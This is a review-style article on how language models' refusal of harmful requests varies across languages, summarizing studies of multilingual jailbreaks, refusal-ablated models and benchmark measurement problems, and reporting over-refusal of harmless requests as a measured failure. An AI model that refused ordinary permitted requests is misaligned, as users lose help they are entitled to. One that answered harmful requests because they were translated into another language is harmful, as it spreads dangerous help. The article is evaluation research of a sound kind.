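# How Safety-Tuned Behavior in Language Models Differs Across Languages, Alone and in Groups

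## What is compared when a model's safety is tested in two languages?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large amount of text. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also train their models to refuse harmful requests, keep a suitable tone and respect ordinary social rules. Most of that training and testing is in English, although people use the models in many other languages. Researchers who study multilingual safety test whether this behavior carries over to other languages, usually by giving the same model the same requests in two languages and comparing the answers.

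*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, defines a safe model as one that avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased output "while remaining useful to users". A model that refused every request in Swahili would produce no harmful Swahili text, but it would not meet this definition because it would be useless to Swahili speakers.

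### From web text to refusal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, a language model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its internal units) to reduce its errors in predicting the next piece of text. The resulting base model can continue a text in any language that appeared often enough in its training data, but developers have not yet trained it to refuse anything.

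English dominates the text available for training language models. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, compared with about 6% each in Spanish and German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). English also predominates in the pretraining data of Apertus, an open model that was deliberately made multilingual. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this data covers 1,811 languages, with all the non-English ones together making up about 40% of the mixture, a share the developers consider much larger than usual. The multilingual material added for the later stages of training covers 149 languages, so the range had already narrowed by a factor of twelve before safety was considered.

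Safety tuning comes after pretraining and usually has two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests paired with good answers, such as a request for help with a burglary and a polite refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce answers of that kind. The second step uses preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer.

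A more direct variant, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a dataset for this method called RefusEU, with over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each pair contains a "chosen" answer that refuses a harmful question and a "rejected" answer that complies, and training makes the refusal more probable relative to the compliant answer. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in which other people had disabled the refusals. Training on all 12 languages reduced the share of harmful English requests that received harmful answers from 74.7% to 1.2%.

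If the pairs are all in English, whether the model refuses in Latvian depends on how well what it learned from them transfers. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe current models, roughly, as gaining ability in many languages from pretraining and then receiving safety training that is largely centered on English.

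A safety instruction is text in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. An online shop might write that its assistant must stay courteous and must not help with anything illegal. Unlike safety tuning, the instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect lasts only as long as the text is present. Anyone who deploys a model can write one, including people who can't afford to retrain the model. The instruction can be in one language while the customer writes in another, so an experiment on safety instructions has to specify whether it changed the language of the instruction, the request, or both. Commercial products often also have a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, so a test of the finished product may measure the filter as much as the model.

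### Refusal, tone and norm compliance

Refusal is the simplest behavior to compare. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to get into a neighbor's email account when asked in English, but explains it when asked in Swahili. Few people would defend this difference, so the standard for refusal is the same outcome in both languages.

Tone is less clear-cut. In English, a model might answer a customer's complaint about a late parcel by apologizing and offering to trace it. In German, it might give the correct information curtly and address the customer, a stranger, with the familiar *du*. The German reply harms no one, but the shop would mind. German also requires a choice between *du* and the formal *Sie* that English does not have, so a researcher cannot compare tone just by counting the same polite words in both languages.

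Norm compliance means following a community's social rules, for instance on deference, fairness or insult. A junior employee might ask a model how to tell the boss about a mistake. Advice to raise it openly at the next meeting may suit an American office. If the question is in Japanese, it may be better to suggest mentioning the mistake privately and indirectly. Giving the same answer in both languages could therefore be a failure, whereas refusals are supposed to match across languages. Language is also only a rough proxy for community, since people speak English in both Lagos and Leeds.

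### The measures and what they can hide

The unsafe-response rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the same 75 harmful requests led to no unsafe answers in English and between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages. The rates in those five languages ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

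For the 50 most straightforward requests, the interval around the English result of zero runs from 0 to 7.1%. The note also cautions that the test cannot show how much each possible cause contributes to the difference between languages. These causes include faulty translation, scoring errors and limited pretraining in the language. When translation has changed the test itself, for example by making a harmful request vague, the resulting difference is a translation confound and is weak evidence about the model's safety.

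Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If a model gets 100 innocent questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and refuses 12 of them, its over-refusal rate is 12%. Without this figure, a low unsafe-response rate is hard to interpret, because a model that refused everything would also have one. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of safety tests, points to one test that avoids this problem by giving credit only when a model withholds forbidden information and also supplies permitted information on a matching task. Solanke's broader criticism is that papers use the same name for measures they define differently. Some attack success rates count every success, others merge successes that used the same strategy, and others grade them by severity, so two papers can both report 20% after measuring different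 things.

The requests often come from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues combined 14 categories of crime with ten styles of adversarial request and kept 1,400 test items per language. An unsafe-response rate of 3% in one language therefore means 42 harmful answers. That rate does not apply to ordinary conversations, since ordinary users rarely write such requests.

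With 12 languages, the set comes to 16,800 answers for each model, too many for most teams to read. Researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The RefusEU team used two judge models and added a third when the two disagreed. A judge can be less accurate in some languages than in others, which creates false differences in measured safety. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless English answers and 6 in 100 harmless Bengali ones, a model that gave only harmless answers in both languages will appear five percentage points less safe in Bengali. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multi-country exercise, addressed this by having human annotators label the answers too, and by using the human label wherever it differed from the judge's.

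A language's resource level is the amount of text available for training models in it. By one common rule, a language is low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The number of speakers doesn't affect the classification. Mustafa and Wu note that Bengali usually counts as low-resource even though it has about 230 million native speakers. They also distinguish a shortage of training text from a shortage of tests and a shortage of institutions able to build tests, since a language can have one of these shortages without the others.

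Resource labels differ from study to study. Swahili is low-resource by the 0.1% rule, but Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, put it in the middle because more curated datasets are available for it than for Hausa. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) classes Vietnamese as high-resource, Thai as medium and Javanese as low. RefusEU, which covers only European languages, classes Polish and Czech as low-resource. An average for "low-resource languages" may therefore include Polish in one paper and Javanese in another, so readers have to check which languages each average covers before comparing them.

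Tone and norms seldom reduce to a yes or no, so studies of them tend to compare average scores. The effect size known as Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around their average:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and J is a correction that shrinks the result slightly when samples are small. Suppose ten English conversations average 4.0 for politeness on a five-point scale and ten Hindi ones average 3.6, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.8. The difference is half a standard deviation and J is 0.96, so g is 0.48, a medium effect by the usual convention. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead, the same 0.4-point difference would give a g of 3.8. Repeated runs of one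 model from the same starting text can be very similar, so a huge effect size in such an experiment may reflect a shift that a reader would barely notice.

### A request, a conversation and a group

The simplest test is one request and one answer. In a conversation with a person, each answer depends on everything said earlier, including the model's own replies. More turns also mean more chances to fail. If each turn independently has a 2% chance of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real turns are not independent, and a person who keeps pushing for an unsafe reply can build on each partial success.

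Onuoha and colleagues cite a case where testing single requests and testing multi-turn conversations gave different results. Adversarial single requests in Swahili drew unsafe responses about 83% of the time from a model of the 2023 generation. When Marx and Dunaiski revisited the question in 2026 with newer commercial models, that weakness had largely gone, but multi-turn conversations in the same low-resource languages still produced harmful responses in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the language. A developer who had tested only single requests would have concluded that the problem was solved. These figures compare single requests with conversations, so they don't show how much better models do in English conversations.

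In a multi-agent simulation, several instances of a model, each playing a character or a player in a game, write to one another over many turns. Almost everything an instance reads comes from the other instances. One insult may set the pattern for the replies that follow, or the others may calm things down, and researchers can't predict which from the rate at which a lone model insults a user. If ten instances send 100 messages each, they produce 1,000 messages, but because these all grew out of one shared history, the run is statistically closer to one observation than to a thousand.

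### How much of the research is in English

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly body. They excluded 28% as unrelated to the subject and sorted the rest by language. The last column below is derived from their counts.

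| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the gap between research on English and research on other languages as growing. It grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the English-only share of papers shows no such trend, because research on other languages expanded about as fast from a much smaller base. Chinese, the second most studied language, has about a tenth as many papers as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% don't state which language they study, so readers can easily mistake their results for facts about models in general.

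Counts of datasets give a similar result. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) found that 113 of 144 open safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English as of December 2024. In Solanke's count from April 2026, 165 of 195 safety benchmarks (85%) are English-only. The two catalogues used different selection rules, so the higher figure is only weak evidence that the English-only share rose, but it is fair evidence that the share did not fall much.

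Safety research beyond English favors high-resource languages. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers and found that 89.7% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, while 7.7% include at least one from the least-resourced. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu examined, 7 mainly target low-resource languages. Developers also disclose little about multilingual safety. Among 24 leading models with published reports, Yong and colleagues found only 5 whose reports describe any multilingual safety work.

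## How much does refusal differ between languages?

The earliest large tests found big differences. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, gave 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, in English and in machine translations into 12 other languages. They translated the answers back into English and labelled each one compliance, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. It complied much less often in languages with more training text, such as Mandarin (3%) and Italian (0.6%).

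The paper's headline figure, 79%, is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages. This is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four, and the rate for each language alone was much lower.

Many answers were also unclear. In Hmong, two-thirds were nonsense, off topic, or a translation of the request instead of a reply. GPT-4 complied with only 29% of Hmong requests, a lower rate than in Zulu. This difference is probably due more to unclear answers than to caution, because among answers that clearly complied or refused, 86% complied in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. Yong and colleagues did not establish whether the unclear answers came from bad translations of the requests or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

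In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used native speakers instead of machine translation to translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The resulting test set, MultiJail, is still in use. In English, both GPT-4 and the cheaper model then behind ChatGPT gave unsafe responses at most 1% of the time. Across three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), the average rates were 10% for GPT-4 and 15% for ChatGPT, about three times the averages for Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

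For ChatGPT, Bengali accounts for much of that result. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of Bengali requests, compared with 8% in both Swahili and high-resource Vietnamese. Without Bengali, its low-resource average falls to 8%, below the 11% average for Arabic, Korean and Thai, which Deng and colleagues class as medium-resource. GPT-4's rates fit the expected order better. Adding an adversarial instruction in English to each request raised all the rates and made the order less clear. ChatGPT then gave unsafe answers to 72% of English requests and 71% of Javanese ones.

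### The same test on newer models

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on 16 newer models from five families. They tested most models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. For each configuration, they collected ten answers to every request in each of the ten languages, about 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 scored the answers. On a sample of 300, its judgments of which answers were safe matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

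| Family | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate across all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 results. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. These 22 results are not independent, since four settings of one model behave much alike. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, about the same proportion. DeepSeek's English result may reflect only a small gap between languages, since its overall rate was 3%.

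Grok answered harmful requests unsafely much more often in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%), averaged over its 16 configurations. Most of the difference came from the versions that answer immediately, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The versions that reason before answering had rates of 10.0% and 6.8%.

Grok's low unsafe-response rate in Bengali might just mean that its Bengali is poor, because a model can't give a dangerous answer to a request it can't read. In the 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 had an unsafe-response rate of only 1.3% in Bengali, but 41% of its Bengali answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another model check Grok's answers for signs that it had not understood the language, such as asking for a translation. The second model flagged 4.0% of answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Removing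 the flagged answers raised the unsafe-response rate by less than one percentage point in each language.

Even if all the flagged Javanese answers had been unsafe, the Javanese rate would have been below 20%, still lower than in English. However, the check counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model would have passed if it refused after recognizing one alarming word in a sentence it otherwise didn't understand. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found models complying in detail in English and giving short refusals in the low-resource language.

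They then repeated the experiment on XSafety, a test set that other researchers had built with machine translation. Again, 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight of them were GPT configurations that had not been in this group before, and the group had eight fewer Grok configurations. The reversal therefore also occurs outside MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

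### Separating the model, the request and the language

An unsafe answer in Bengali might come from a careless model or from a request that is hard to handle in any language. It might also reflect a general weakness in Bengali, or something odd about that one request in Bengali. A plain unsafe-response rate mixes all of these. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

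P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is the model's general robustness, the counterpart of a pupil's ability.
- δ (delta) is how much more or less robust that model is in the language than in English. For Grok it is mostly positive.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model.
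- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language, once everything else has been taken into account.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

The function σ turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so the probability depends only on the model and the request.

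Without further constraints, the calculation could not distinguish a hard language from one in which most requests happen to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language and held their τ close to zero. For the other 275, they assumed that τ was near zero unless the data clearly showed otherwise. The choice of English as the baseline made little difference. When any of the other nine languages was the baseline instead, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

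Take a MultiJail request for help hot-wiring a car. Zhang and colleagues estimate its τ at 8.2 in Bengali and 2.4 in Chinese, and report that models answered it safely 43% and 88% of the time in those languages. Suppose that θ is 0.9, β is −6.6 and α is 0.39, and leave δ and γ at zero for simplicity. (These values are illustrative, picked so that the formula reproduces the two reported rates.)

- English: 0.39 × (0.9 + 6.6) = 2.9, so P(safe) is 95%.
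- Bengali: 0.39 × (0.9 + 6.6 − 8.2) = −0.3, so P(safe) is 43%.
- Chinese: 0.39 × (0.9 + 6.6 − 2.4) = 2.0, so P(safe) is 88%.

The same model goes from nearly always responding safely to responding unsafely more than half the time, with no change in its general robustness or in how it handles Bengali overall. This request is an extreme case. The median absolute value of τ is 0.46, and about four in ten values are negative, meaning the request was easier to handle safely outside English. With an average α of 2.7, a request that a model answers safely 94% of the time in English would be answered safely 82% of the time with a τ of 0.46, or 98% with a τ of −0.46.

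Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different facts predict whether an answer is safe, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Knowing only the language gave 0.53. Knowing only the model gave 0.70, and adding the language raised that to just 0.71. The full formula reached 0.94, compared with 0.89 without τ. Language affects safety mostly on particular requests, and much less as a general handicap in languages like Swahili or Thai.

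### What translation accounts for

A native speaker who reviewed the Bengali translation of the hot-wiring request found that it asks how to warm up a car. Explaining that is harmless, yet 57% of the Bengali answers counted as unsafe. This is a translation confound in the strict sense, and it is conspicuous because the hot-wiring request accounts for 7 of the 15 largest values of τ across all the languages.

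Across the whole test set, translation quality explained little of the variation in τ. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures and found that better translations had slightly lower τ. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation (the correlation squared). Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations by hand, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

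The raters found more bad translations than one would expect in a set that native speakers had written and checked. They judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible, and another 66 had noticeable problems. Six of the severe mistranslations were among the 50 items with the largest values of τ, compared with about two expected by chance. One of the six changed a question about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it.

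The 1% figure is probably too low. The automatic measures agreed only loosely with the native speakers' ratings, especially in Chinese, and a noisy measure of translation quality will understate the effect of that quality. The hand ratings also left out Swahili and Javanese, where large prompt-specific gaps were most common. These gaps appeared in 44% of the non-anchor requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Still, the effect of translation would have to be many times larger than estimated to be the main cause.

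Culture may account for some of the rest. The raters looked at 30 requests with perfect translations but very large τ, and thought that 12 involved something that doesn't carry over well between cultures, such as US Social Security numbers or the FBI. Thirty requests are too few to show how common this is. The judge models also disagreed somewhat more often on requests with large τ, but the relationship was weak.

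### Refusing too much and protecting too little

Another problem with MultiJail is that some of its requests may not be harmful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English requests look, and it rated 45 as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer it is scored as safe, even though it has failed to help a worried customer.

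Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it worse at other tasks, which unsafe-response rates don't measure. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on examples in ten languages. As they increased the share of safety examples from zero to 100%, the rate of safe answers rose from 60% to 91%, but accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions fell from 47% to 35%.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether that price is the same in every language. They took four open models and compared each with a modified copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that makes it refuse. This gave them two measures for each language:

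- Safety gain is the unsafe-response rate of the modified copy minus that of the original, measured on MultiJail. Gemma-3 in English went from 83.8% without refusals to 5.4% with them, a gain of 78.4 points.
- Safety cost is how often a judge model finds the modified copy's answer more useful than the original's, on harmless requests that look harmful. At 50%, the two are equally useful.

The comparison with a modified copy is meant to cancel out differences in ability between languages. If Gemma-3 writes poor Thai, both copies do, so the safety cost is unaffected. The main comparison covered English and five other languages, with 300 harmless requests in each. The table gives the difference from English in percentage points, first for safety gain and then for safety cost. Where the first number is negative and the second is positive, the language has a smaller safety gain and a higher safety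 cost than English, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty.

| Language | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma-3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.0 / −6.0 | +0.6 / +5.6 | −1.0 / +16.1 | +0.3 / −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | −3.8 / +1.8 | −1.3 / +11.6 | −1.6 / +20.1 | −2.5 / −10.4 |
| Arabic | −4.1 / +4.6 | +0.6 / +12.9 | −2.2 / +19.3 | −1.9 / −13.3 |
| Korean | −5.7 / +3.8 | +1.9 / +12.2 | −1.9 / +20.1 | −7.0 / −13.6 |
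| Thai | +2.5 / −1.2 | −2.5 / +12.5 | +0.6 / +21.1 | −1.6 / −12.4 |

Vietnamese gets the double penalty on three of the four models, Arabic and Korean on two each, and Chinese and Thai on one each. Yoon and colleagues say that most non-English languages get it. That is true for Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, where it appears in 9 of 15 combinations of language and model. Qwen3 has no double penalties, so across all four models the count is 9 of 20.

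For many of these double penalties, the evidence of weaker protection is also thin. Gemma's shortfalls in safety gain are 3 to 7 answers out of 315, which could easily be chance. Llama's protection is clearly weaker in some languages. It gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of requests in English, 16.2% in Vietnamese and 15.2% in Arabic. Llama's other penalty is small, however, and in Vietnamese it disappears when only answers of similar length are compared. Arabic on Llama is the most convincing case of a double penalty.

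The extra safety cost outside English is better supported for Gemma and Qwen2.5. It shrinks by about 30% when the answers compared are of similar length. Most of it is tied to requests near the boundary of what a model should refuse, since on ordinary requests unrelated to safety, Gemma's average gap falls from 19.3 points to 6.2 and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to roughly zero. The word "cost" is slightly misleading, because the judge preferred the original Gemma to the copy without refusals in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. Gemma's safety cost is about 18% in English and 34% to 39% in the other five languages, all below 50%.

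Over-refusal is part of the explanation. These are the percentages of harmless requests that the original models refused in the hardest of the three sets Yoon and colleagues used:

| Language | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 |

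Each figure is based on 100 requests, so gaps of a few points mean little, but Gemma refused 53% of harmless requests in Vietnamese and 22% in English, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Resource level doesn't explain the pattern. Yoon and colleagues also tested French, a high-resource language outside the main five, and Llama refused 33% of the requests and Gemma 46%. In the two easier sets, refusals differed much less between languages, and most of the extra loss in helpfulness came from less specific or less complete answers.

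Qwen3 was the exception again. Its safety cost was highest in English, as it was when Yoon and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with English-only safety data. They attribute the low cost in other languages to safety tuning that doesn't take effect there. That explanation fits Korean, where Qwen3's unsafe-response rate was 10.2%, compared with 6.7% in English, but it fits Chinese less well, because the rate there was only 3.5%.

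This pattern may not hold in other languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, includes harmless requests in English and six African languages. Models often refused close to half of these requests, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. However, a larger share of answers missed the point in the African languages than in English.

### What is left of the claim

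The old gap remains in small open models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four of them on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of the English requests and 7% of the Somali ones. Gemma-2-9B had the highest Somali refusal rate of the four, at 60%, compared with 100% in English. These rates don't directly measure how often the models gave unsafe answers, because a model that fails to refuse may produce gibberish. But Llama's drop from 100% to 7% clearly shows that its refusals mostly failed to carry over to Somali.

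Results are mixed for larger and newer open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight models on 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages, and on harmless requests with the same sentence structure.

| Model | Unsafe in English (%) | Unsafe in translation, average (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
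| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Tested only in English, Olmo looks as safe as GPT-OSS and much safer than Llama, but in translation it is the least safe of the eight models. GPT-OSS is safe in both, partly because it refuses almost a third of harmless requests. The last column probably overstates over-refusal, since human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Qwen3.5 has almost no gap between English and translation and little over-refusal on these requests, so a model can be safe in many languages without refusing many harmless requests.

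Llama-3.3-70B was least safe in English in this test but safest in English in Yoon and colleagues' test. The two tests used different requests and languages, and an average over dozens of languages may include some in which Llama writes too poorly to be dangerous. Gemma-4's results also reversed, from safer in translation to less safe, when Neuwinger and colleagues switched to a second set of 500 requests. Olmo and the two original Apertus models were less safe in translation on both sets.

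It is no longer generally true that models are less safe in low-resource languages. Several recent models are about as safe in translation as in English, and Grok is considerably safer in Bengali. The claim was a fair summary of OpenAI's models in 2023, and it still describes some models, including small open ones in languages such as Somali. A good result in English is still poor evidence about how the same model will behave in another language. Olmo, for example, gave no unsafe answers in English, but about one in seven of its answers in translation were unsafe.

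## How much of the difference comes from translation and scoring?

Every rate in the previous section depends not only on the model but also on how the requests were translated and how a person or a judge model scored the answers. A mistake in either can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the request-specific gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured, but native speakers had translated their main test set. Tests that cover dozens of languages usually rely on machine translation, which is often weakest in the languages of most interest.

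| What goes wrong | Harmless example | Effect on the measured unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation softens or garbles the request | "How do I pick a lock?" becomes "How do I choose a lock?" | Too low or too high |
| The model doesn't understand, and its answer counts as safe | Asked in Igbo how to pick a lock, it writes about painting doors | Too low |
| The answer is nonsense, and it counts as unsafe | The model repeats the question ten times, and a program that searches for words of refusal finds none | Too high |
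| The judge model reads one language worse | A Marathi reply thanks the user and then declines, and the judge notices only the thanks | Too low or too high |
| The harm is local | A request for chewing gum to resell is innocent in Norway, but Singapore bans most sales of gum | Too low or too high |

The effect of a bad translation depends on which version of the question the judge model is given. If a question about picking a lock is mistranslated as one about choosing a lock, advice on choosing one looks harmless next to the translation but may look like an attempt to help a burglar next to the English original. Scoring can also misrepresent a model that knows little Igbo. The model will look safe if the scorer looks for harmful content, and dangerous if the scorer counts everything except a refusal as unsafe.

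### Models that look safe because they don't understand

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured comprehension separately from safety by asking models to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request. Four small models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The other models tested identified the goal of 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in those languages.

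Judged by harmful answers alone, the small models seemed safer in the four languages than in English, with an average rate of 52.7% compared with 64.3%. However, 70.1% of their harmless English answers were refusals, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in the six other languages tested. Most of the remaining harmless answers were failures. Refusals made up about a quarter of all English answers. In a language with the average harm rate of the four and the lowest refusal share, they would make up only about 11%, so the models would seem safer there than in English despite refusing less. The comprehension test used separate answers from the safety test, so the results don't prove that the models failed on the same requests they had misunderstood.

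*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found a similar problem in Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba request, although they refused many English ones, and low measured harm in Yoruba often came from poor comprehension. Aya 101 was deliberately trained on Yoruba, so a model can fail to follow requests even in a language it was meant to support. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and had a low unsafe-response rate in all three, which is much better evidence of safety.

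A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how partly harmful answers were counted. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of models in Indian languages, grades refusals, hints, partly harmful answers and fully harmful answers separately. Llama 3.1 8B gave partly harmful answers to 17.0% of requests in Marathi and 24.6% in Punjabi. Counting these as unsafe rather than safe would raise the unsafe rate by 7.6 percentage points more in Punjabi than in Marathi, without any change in the model's answers.

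### Counting only requests that were safe in English

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), from the evaluation company Welo Data, appears to describe the same study. Commercial systems translated the requests, people checked samples, and an automated grader scored more than 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 for each model in each language. Welo Data sells multilingual safety testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding large gaps.

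Migone didn't use the plain unsafe-response rate, but a rate that depends on the same model's behavior in English:

bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in translation / requests safe in English

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 40% of requests in English and 45% in Hausa. Most of its unsafe Hausa answers probably have little to do with Hausa, because the model often answers unsafely in English too. Welo Data found some models like this, with high rates of unsafe answers in every language and a rise of less than 6 points outside English. The largest rises, of 20 to 25 points, occurred in models that were safer in English. Leaving out requests that got unsafe answers in English separates the effect of translation from a model's general tendency to answer unsafely.

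On this measure, Migone's average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Part of any bypass rate is due to chance, because a model may answer the same request differently the next time. If a model answers certain requests unsafely one time in ten in every language, rerunning the ones it handled safely in English would give a "bypass rate" of 10% even if the second run were also in English. A bypass rate should therefore be compared with the rate from a repeated English run.

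The risk was concentrated in some language families, which were broadly the same across the ten models. Welo Data puts the odds of an unsafe answer 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. But all ten models received the same translations, which makes their similar results weaker evidence. A translation system can produce fragments or endlessly repeated words in languages it handles badly. If that happened throughout one family, all ten models might give odd results there. Migone found that such degenerate translations could account for the similar ordering of the families across models.

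Differences between the models are harder to attribute to translation, because every model received the same faulty translations. Migone found that the pattern across language families varied significantly from model to model, and that this variation remained after every control. There is therefore stronger evidence that models differ in how well their safety carries over to other languages than that particular language families are inherently risky.

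*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gave two small models the same requests in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe requests about as often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. If translation had made the Turkish requests harmless, Qwen should have refused fewer of them too. Most of Llama's drop is therefore probably real, although clumsy Turkish could have confused Llama more than Qwen.

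### How the same answers can reverse a ranking

Migone calculated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes, which take safety in English into account in different ways. All three are supposed to estimate the same quantity, and Migone applied them to the same model answers, but nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme.

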